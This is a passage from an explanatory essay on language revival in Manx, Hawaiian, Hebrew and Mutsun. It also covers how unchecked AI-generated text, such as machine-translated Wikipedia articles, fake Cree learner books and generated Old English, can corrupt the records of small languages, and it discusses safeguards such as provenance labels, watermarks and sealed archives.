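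Anyone who tested these speakers only by translation would have missed the English construction entirely and overestimated how often they used the old endings. The groups were small, and the researcher asked the conversation questions in English, which might have encouraged English patterns. Even so, the contrast suggests that a checker should look at what people or models produce freely, as well as their answers to test questions.

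### Revived Hawaiian beside native speakers

Hawaiian never became dormant. Families from the small island of Niʻihau still pass it on to their children, and in 2002 NeSmith put the number of native speakers at 800 to 1,000. Most other speakers today learned it at school or university. Linguists can therefore ask native speakers about the new variety these learners speak, which nobody can do for Manx.

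NeSmith learned Hawaiian from his grandmother before he studied it at university, and he listed 17 differences. The table shows some of them.

| Feature | Native speakers | School-taught speakers |
|---|---|---|
| The letter *w* | Three common pronunciations | Consistently like English *v* |
| *penei*, "like this" | *penei* | *peinei* |
| *hoʻi* on its own | "Go home" | "Come back" |
| "Sink" | *kapu holoi* | *kinika* |
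| "Weather" | Various expressions | *anilā*, a recent invention |

These generalisations come from long experience, not counts, so they don't show how many people speak each way. The measurements Gilbert reviews are more precise but cover very few people. Piccolo (2005) measured the vowels of one native speaker from Niʻihau and one university-educated teacher, and found English patterns in the teacher's. Parker Jones (2018) studied one young man whose parents had learned Hawaiian as a second language, and found that he always pronounced *w* as *v*. Both results fit NeSmith's description, but with only one or two speakers in each study, it is hard to separate a feature of the new variety from one person's habits.

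Other differences concern what people would normally say. Native speakers say *ke ua nei* for "it is raining", but learners may add *ʻo ia*, "he, she or it", to match the English "it". K. L. Wong, a Hawaiian linguist, considers the longer sentence grammatically possible but not the normal way to say it. A grammar checker would therefore miss a difference that a native speaker would notice.

Learners had few chances to hear a native speaker. In 2001–02, Hawaiian immersion schools outside the Niʻihau community had 1,621 pupils, and only one of their 121 teachers was a native speaker. New speakers therefore learned mostly from other new speakers. Contact with native speakers helps, but NeSmith also knew people who had spent years with them and kept their English accents. According to Gilbert, a 1996 dissertation found that immersion pupils could still use the language after only a year or two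 and resembled native speakers in many ways, apart from systematic errors that may have come from English.

### Is Israeli Hebrew a hybrid?

Zuckermann thinks that any attempt to bring back a sleeping language inevitably produces a hybrid of that language and the revivers' mother tongues. He calls Modern Hebrew "Israeli" and argues that it differs from biblical Hebrew in both type and ancestry. He urges revivers to embrace the mixture instead of demanding perfect authenticity.

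Opponents reply that Modern Hebrew is still Hebrew. Its basic vocabulary is mostly old, and it still forms verbs by fitting vowels around a root of consonants, as biblical Hebrew did. Every language borrows words, and English remained a Germanic language after taking thousands from French. Hebrew had also stayed in use for prayer, scholarship and letters between Jews in different countries. In the comments on Language Log's *Can a dead language be revived?* (2022), one reader argues that Hebrew never died, so people only had to bring it back into everyday speech.

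That long history weakens some of Zuckermann's evidence. The revivers had read rabbinic and medieval Hebrew as well as the Bible, and writers of those periods often put the subject first. Yiddish may have encouraged that order without being its only source. *Ma nishma* is much harder to explain without Yiddish or its neighbours, since the whole phrase matches. But one phrase, or even hundreds, can't show that a language has two parents. Both sides can accept every example and still disagree about how much mixing makes a hybrid, and whether a language's ancestry depends on its words and grammar or on who taught it to whom. Zuckermann has good evidence that Yiddish influenced the revived language, but a weaker case for treating the result as a different language.

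His claim about revivals in general is easier to test. Manx, Kaurna and Hawaiian all show influence from the learners' first language, as he would expect. He also advises revivers to concentrate on basic words and verb forms, because sounds and word order are harder to recover. The Manx evidence only partly fits this. Speakers of revived Manx kept an unwritten detail of pronunciation but rarely use some verb endings in conversation. What learners recover seems to depend on both the type of feature and what they heard.

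Lewin doubts that Hebrew is the best model for other revivals. Children soon grew up with Hebrew as their main language, and later learners had to adapt to how they spoke. Nearly all Manx speakers still learn it as a second language, and each new group can change it again. This allows more errors, but learners can also still correct old ones.

### Accuracy and acceptance

The form that most accurately matches past speech may not be the one that today's community accepts as its own. In one Aboriginal language that Zuckermann worked on, there is ample evidence that the old speakers placed the emotions in the stomach, but today's custodians of the language told him they feel it should be the heart. He suspects the influence of English. He thinks a linguist may try to persuade the community but must then accept its decision about what is correct in the revived language.

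Some people object that it is a hoax to claim to speak a language learned only from old notes and not from fluent speakers. Warner and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they can't guarantee that Mutsun ancestors would understand a future fluent speaker. But they argue that revived Mutsun is closer to the ancestors' language than English, the obvious alternative, and that a community has the right to decide whether to speak its own language. They also compare Mutsun with Hebrew, which Israelis widely accept as Hebrew although it has changed a great deal since the Bible. In their experience, the objection nearly always comes from outside the community.

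These are good reasons to revive a language, though they don't show that the result is accurate. Warner and colleagues also rightly point out that all languages change. But when parents pass a language on, each generation can usually understand the one before, whereas a learner's misreading of a notebook can cause a sudden break. The charge of a hoax would be fair against someone who passed off a reconstructed sentence as Solórsano's, but not against people who say openly where they had to guess.

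Warner and colleagues report a narrower objection from the Australian linguist R. M. W. Dixon, who held that new words in a dormant language are inherently illegitimate because non-native speakers create them. Rob Amery, a linguist who works with the Kaurna community, replied that a word can gain legitimacy from the way people choose it. In Kaurna workshops, community members and linguists suggest words and respond to one another's suggestions. Wesley Leonard has also argued, from the Myaamia community's experience, that revived languages are legitimate.

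Dixon questions who has the authority of a native speaker, and Amery explains how a community can make decisions without one. Amery has the better case for most modern objects, such as the telephone in Mutsun, because there is no original word to get wrong. Accuracy still matters in how people build the new word. Mutsun speakers called hot springs *takkaSmin sii*, "hot-one water", and the project used the same pattern to make *koseSmin sii*, "frothy-one water", for cola, so a fluent speaker would have recognised the grammar even if they might not have guessed the drink.

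Accuracy can also affect whether other people accept a revived language. Amery wanted Kaurna learners to sound more like speakers of living Aboriginal languages, partly because those speakers might call the revival a hoax if they heard strong English accents. On the Isle of Man, *Constructing “Traditional Manx”* (2025) describes a community in which many people care more about using the language than about accuracy, and treat new forms as natural change. Others have recently returned to the old texts and recordings, which are now online, some simply because they want a clearer model than the varied usage around them.

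Native speakers of Hawaiian have had mixed reactions to the new variety. Maluʻihi Lee, born in 1929, said that university students could hear her but not understand her, and that she didn't blame them because they were used to the university's way of speaking. According to *Olelo Niihau Study Final Report*, the Niʻihau community regards its language as separate from the Hawaiian in most schools. Gilbert, who learned Hawaiian as a second language, thinks people should accept the new variety as a language with "two mothers", traditional Hawaiian and the learners' first language, but he also urges learners to spend more time with native speakers.

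Accepting the new variety becomes more of a problem when people use it to correct the old one. Gilbert describes native speakers whom others judged wrong because their speech didn't match textbooks. One man born on Niʻihau said that people on Kauaʻi called his community's speech sloppy, and that a teacher told him he belonged in special education. At a community gathering, another Niʻihau man held up the standard Hawaiian dictionary and said his family had never needed it: "My father was the dictionary. And now I am the dictionary." Its compilers had learned much of what they knew from people like his father, and he was a more reliable source than the book on how his family spoke.

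## When unchecked output becomes part of the record

The compilers of the standard Hawaiian dictionary had at least learned from native speakers, but AI models wrote some of the books and web pages that learners now find, and nobody competent read them before they were published. A bad page misleads its readers and can also make later checks less reliable, because people judge new sentences against whatever text they have.

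Suppose no source records the Mutsun word for "ladder".

1. A learner asks a model for a sentence about a ladder, and the model makes up a plausible word.
2. The learner puts the sentence on a website without saying where the word came from.
3. Other learners copy it into their lessons. An AI company collects all these pages, and its next model learns the word.
4. Someone who doubts the word looks it up, finds it on five websites and in the new model's answers, and accepts it.

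Like the guru's followers, the five websites add no evidence for the first model's guess, but the person in step 4 can't see that. If learners like the word, it can become good revived Mutsun. The problem is that it now looks like one of Solórsano's words.

Mistakes in books written by people can do this too, as the mistaken Manx rule for "to meet" did for some seventy years. Models make it much faster, since a model could write more Mutsun in a week than Harrington took down in eight years.

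A small shift in how often a form appears is harder to notice than an invented word, which can at least be traced. Suppose again that 80% of the pronouns in the Mutsun notes are attached, and that a model, because of English, always uses attached pronouns 6 percentage points less often than the text it learned from. In each round, the model adds as much text as the record already contains. A checker samples 100 pronouns from the new text, counts how many are attached, and accepts the text if the count falls within the range expected for 95% of such samples from the current record.

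| Round | Attached in new text (%) | Range accepted (%) | Machine-written share of record afterwards (%) | Attached in record afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 72–88 | 50 | 77 |
| 2 | 71 | 69–85 | 75 | 74 |
| 3 | 68 | 66–82 | 88 | 71 |
| 4 | 65 | 63–79 | 94 | 68 |

A typical page passes every time, though a checker who had kept to the original notes would have rejected it from the second round on. By the fourth round, the actual checker's standard has moved so far that a genuine page of Solórsano's with 80 attached pronouns would fail.

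### Small-language Wikipedias

The best-known case began without AI, when an American teenager who couldn't speak Scots wrote some 20,000 articles for the Scots edition of Wikipedia, according to the Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020). The centre says the author was 12 in about 2008 and 19 in August 2020, so at least one of these figures is wrong. Some Scots speakers had been saying for years that something was wrong. Then a Reddit user called Ultach showed that the articles contained almost no Scots vocabulary and followed English grammar throughout. More than 100 people offered to rewrite them.

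Someone with a Scots dictionary and a few old texts could have found this out even if every speaker had died, because the articles were so close to English. Scots has plenty of speakers who could have judged the articles, but few were checking, and the articles stayed up for years.

Greenlandic had a similar shortage. It has roughly 60,000 speakers, but over two decades only one or two Greenlanders contributed to its Wikipedia. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) explains why a committee decided that September to close it. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translators, and later AI tools, had often produced nonsense. The only active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had been deleting it. Academic training was therefore enough to recognize the nonsense, but spotting small errors in a fluent article might have taken a native speaker.

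Jacob Judah's 2025 investigation for MIT Technology Review, *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, found the same problem elsewhere. Volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations. In the edition for Inuktitut, a language of Arctic Canada, Judah's audit suggested that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences had machine-made passages.

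Closing an edition doesn't remove its text from the datasets companies have already collected. For a language with little else online, that text may be a large part of what a model learns from. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues found in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) that machine translations made up a large fraction of all web text in such languages.

### Language books by invented authors

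In 2024 a series of books for learners of Indigenous languages appeared on Amazon. The Plains Cree volumes were credited to Thomas Bear, supposedly a distinguished expert. When APTN News showed a sample to Kevin Lewis, who teaches Plains Cree, he saw within seconds that something was wrong (*Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book after being contacted by APTN News*). Most of the words were mistranslated or made up. The book was also about adjectives, which Lewis says don't fully exist in Cree.

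In *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence* (2024), the linguist Antti Arppe checked the first entries of the verb and noun books and found that five of the eight verbs and three of the seven nouns were entirely wrong.

| Cree word | Meaning in the book | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *amisk* | time | beaver |
| *êkwa* | thing | and |
| *mîcisow* | get | he or she has a meal |
| *itêw* | be | he or she speaks to someone |
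| *nâpêw* | man | man |

These are all real Cree words, so counting how often they occur in genuine texts would not have exposed the mistakes. Looking the words up in a dictionary would have, and checking a grammar would have shown that some example sentences had the wrong verb endings. Other warning signs could be spotted without knowing Cree. APTN News found no trace of Thomas Bear outside Amazon, and a search for the book's ISBN returned nothing.

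Arppe suspected that a chatbot had written the books, and got similar material by asking ChatGPT for common Cree words. In one answer *kīhkīw* meant "to sing" and in another it meant "big". *Mīcisow* was "to eat" in one list and "good" in the next. Words can have two meanings, but so many changes would make even someone who had never heard Cree suspicious. Readers of a printed book don't get this clue because they see only one of the model's answers.

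Experienced people noticed the other books too. Becking describes in *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern* how Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, a language coordinator who collects Ojibwe materials, bought the verb book and found it "riddled with inaccurate translations". She thought it would look like a great resource at first glance, which is how a beginner would see it. Members of the Abenaki First Nation objected to similar books in December 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can AI Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?*

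Amazon withdrew the Plains Cree adjective book after APTN News contacted it. The Ojibwe series became unavailable after complaints but returned under new listings. In March 2026, CBC News reported in *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* that experts were still warning about AI-generated dictionaries.

Arppe also lists Norn among the languages with such books. Norn was the Scandinavian language of Orkney and Shetland, and it died out in the nineteenth century, so no speaker like Kevin Lewis is left to check them. A reader could look up single words in Jakob Jakobsen's dictionary, which he based on what Shetlanders still remembered in the 1890s. That would expose a mistake like *amisk*. A wrong but plausible verb ending would be much harder to detect, because very little connected Norn text survives.

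Arppe checked the Sanskrit book against Google Translate and found that some of the words matched. This is a reasonable quick test, but it will become less informative if translation systems learn from books like these.

### Koryak and Manx

Koryak, a language of the Kamchatka peninsula in Russia's far east, has fewer than 2,500 speakers, but that is enough to test an AI model's output properly. When a researcher at Kamchatka State University asked a model to speak Koryak, the result fell far short of headlines about AI saving dying languages, according to CNews' *Может ли ИИ спасти вымирающий язык?* (2026). A speaker can reject a wrong sentence even if no book contains anything like it, then give the correct version. Writing down both the rejected sentence and the correction improves the record, even when the model fails the test.

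In a revived language, the judges are usually learners themselves. When Google Translate added Manx, the heritage body Culture Vannin and many local people noticed wrong translations, according to 3FM's *Give AI tool time to learn Manx, says Culture Vannin*. So speakers can catch plain errors, but they would be less likely to object if the tool used *er-ash* for "back", since many of them use it too. Culture Vannin asked people to give the tool time to learn, but time will help only if someone supplies good Manx. Otherwise the tool may learn from its own translations.

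### Enlarging the Old English corpus

About three million words of Old English survive. Salazar Alva, Núñez and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Generation of Old English*, set out to generate more text in the language. They trained a small Llama model on the genuine texts, had GPT-4o mini write new passages in modern English, and had the Llama model translate these into Old English.

They also used generated text in a safer way. To get more training examples, they had the model translate real Old English into modern English, then trained it to translate in the other direction. Any mistakes were in the modern English input, so the model still learned to produce Old English from genuine examples. Together with an earlier stage of training on genuine texts, this raised the model's score for resemblance to reference translations from 26 to 65 out of 100.

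Adding the generated Old English to the corpus is riskier, because its mistakes then become part of what later readers consult. Expert reviewers scored each text out of 10, and a text needed at least 7 to be included.

| What the reviewers scored | Average |
|---|---|
| Inflection | 9.0 |
| Word order | 9.0 |
| Choice of words | 9.1 |
| Sense | 7.8 |
| Overall | 8.7 |

Salazar Alva and colleagues don't report how many reviewers there were, how many texts they scored, how often they agreed, or whether they were independent of the project. It is also unclear whether the threshold applied to the average score. If it did, a text could pass with scores of 9, 9, 9 and 1.

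One text was a remedy for sore eyes, in which "she shall take woad and yarrow, for they all answered". The reviewers gave it 9, 8, 10 and 7, an average of 8.5, though the last clause makes no sense. In another text, people ask how many salves someone has, and the answer is seven crabs and a roebuck. This looks like a reworking of the Gospel of Mark, where Jesus asks the disciples how many loaves they have and they say seven. Some of the good grammar may therefore come from the Gospel, and anyone counting phrases in the enlarged corpus would count the Gospel's wording twice.

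The reviewers know Old English only from the texts that survive. They can recognise a wrong ending, but they can't tell whether a well-formed sentence would have sounded odd in the year 1000. They noticed that the model tended not to produce some less common structures, such as subjects that aren't in the nominative case. (An example is *me thyncth*, "to me it seems", which survives as "methinks".) If genuine texts had such subjects in 4% of their sentences and generated texts in 1%, a corpus with equal amounts of each would have them in 2.5%. The corpus would then understate how common these subjects were, even if every sentence in it were correct.

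The reviewers' standard for vocabulary could also become circular. They rated a word highly if it occurred in the surviving texts. If later reviewers look words up in the enlarged corpus instead, they may find a word there only because a model used it.

Salazar Alva and colleagues acknowledge that generated text raises questions about authenticity and call for systematic comparison with the surviving texts. Their material could help train a tool that finds names or tags parts of speech, provided the material stays in a separate, clearly labelled collection.

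### Models trained on models' text

Rare forms can disappear even if a model has no bias. As with the field notes, a form that should occur once in a thousand sentences has a 14% chance of not appearing in 2,000 generated sentences. Suppose the next model trains only on those 2,000 sentences and generates another 2,000. A missing form can't return, and one that appeared only once or twice may disappear. After five rounds of generation, the chance that the form is gone is about 54%.

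Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed a version of this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting genuine text, rose from about 20 to 28 when later models saw none of the original data. When they kept 10% of the original data in each round, performance got only slightly worse.

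Replacing all the genuine text is an extreme condition, since people usually add new text to what already exists. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. When the data accumulated, the error stayed below

first model's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = first model's error × π²/6

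which is about 1.64 times the first model's error, however many rounds there are. Their experiments with language models also found that accumulating data prevented collapse.

This reassuring calculation concerns random errors, which partly cancel out, but transfer from English pushes in the same direction every time. Accumulation slows this kind of drift a great deal but doesn't stop it. If the model in the pronoun example added only as much text in each round as the original notes contain, the record would fall from 80% attached pronouns to 72% after four rounds and 55% after a hundred.

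Checking the output before training on it can help more. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that even an imperfect verifier can prevent collapse by selecting the better examples. A developer can therefore train a model on its own mathematical proofs fairly safely if a proof assistant has accepted them. But a verifier for Mutsun would have to do better than chance on questions that nobody can judge.

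### Marking guesses and keeping the originals

Editors of damaged texts have long kept their guesses separate from the evidence. Under the Leiden Conventions, which scholars agreed on in 1931, an editor puts lost letters in square brackets, so the transcription of a broken stone might read "the peo[ple of Ath]ens". A dot under a letter means it is damaged and the reading is uncertain. Angle brackets enclose letters the mason left out by mistake.

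Nine decades of use have shown that the system is practical, but they aren't a controlled test of whether it stops errors from spreading. The marks protect the record only if whoever copies it keeps and uses them, and Ithaca was trained on the bracketed guesses even though they were marked.

Apollo, a model the Austrian Academy of Sciences is developing to restore and search Greek inscriptions and papyri, raises the same issue. In the comments on languagehat's *AI Model for Ancient Papyri* (2026), Stephen Goranson asks for editions that separate what someone can read from what the model has restored. He also wants to know whether a restoration relies on, say, a standard legal phrase from the same time and place. Giving the reason for a restoration would be more useful than a bracket alone, because a reader could then check it.

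A *provenance label* records where a text came from. The article *Koryak language* in LLMpedia, an encyclopedia that models write for a research project, lists the model that produced it and carries a warning that the model worked from memory and may have invented things. A reader who finds a figure of about 1,700 speakers there knows to check it elsewhere. But such labels depend on the publisher's honesty. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated content, but the Cree books still appeared under the name of an invented expert.

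Researchers have done some testing of labels that the writer can't easily omit. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) describes a method that slightly changes a model's choice of words in a pattern that software can detect later. In a trial on nearly 20 million Google Gemini responses, users rated marked and unmarked text about equally. But heavy rewriting or translation weakens the mark, and someone who wants to hide the source can use a model that doesn't add one.

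A sealed copy preserves the original record even if people are dishonest about new text. To make one, an archive saves the notes as they stood on a certain date and publishes a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one letter gives a different code, so anyone can later confirm that their copy is unaltered. Engineers have tested this technique thoroughly. The sealed copy also preserves old mistakes, including Mason's "sparrow", so corrections should go in a separate file that refers to the original.

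A cutoff date would also help with collections that keep growing. 404 Media warns that AI-written books could distort Google's Ngram Viewer, which researchers use to track how often words appear in print. A version restricted to older books would avoid most of this distortion. The training experiments also support keeping original data, though the researchers knew exactly which data was original.

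### Asking the last speakers

Some evidence isn't in any archive yet. In September 2026 the linguist Olga Kazakevich said that two languages in Russia, Itelmen and Mednyj Aleut, have one competent speaker each (Мамаев 2026, *В Институте языкознания РАН назвали самые редкие языки России*). The last native speaker of Itelmen, Lyudmila Pravdoshina, is helping linguists record it. Linguists could also ask her to judge sentences, including ones written by models, and keep a list of those she rejects. The Mutsun notes contain almost no rejected sentences.

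At 40 sentences an hour, 50 hours would produce 2,000 verdicts. If 200 were repeats, they would show how consistent she is. The linguists could publish half of the verdicts for learners and keep the rest sealed as a held-out test for future models. The Frisian experiment shows that collecting native speakers' judgements on roughly this scale is feasible, but not how useful the judgements would be after the speakers had gone.

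One person's verdicts would have limits even now. Pravdoshina speaks the northern dialect, while the ten or so people who learned Itelmen as adults speak the southern one, so she might reject a correct southern form. Her rejections would also reflect the mistakes today's models make, and later models may make different ones. It would therefore be sensible to ask her about sentences that differ in only one ending, whether or not any model has got that ending wrong.

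Translators, programmers and doctors could do the same before their skills erode from relying on AI. They could judge a set of outputs without help, write down their reasons, and store the results.
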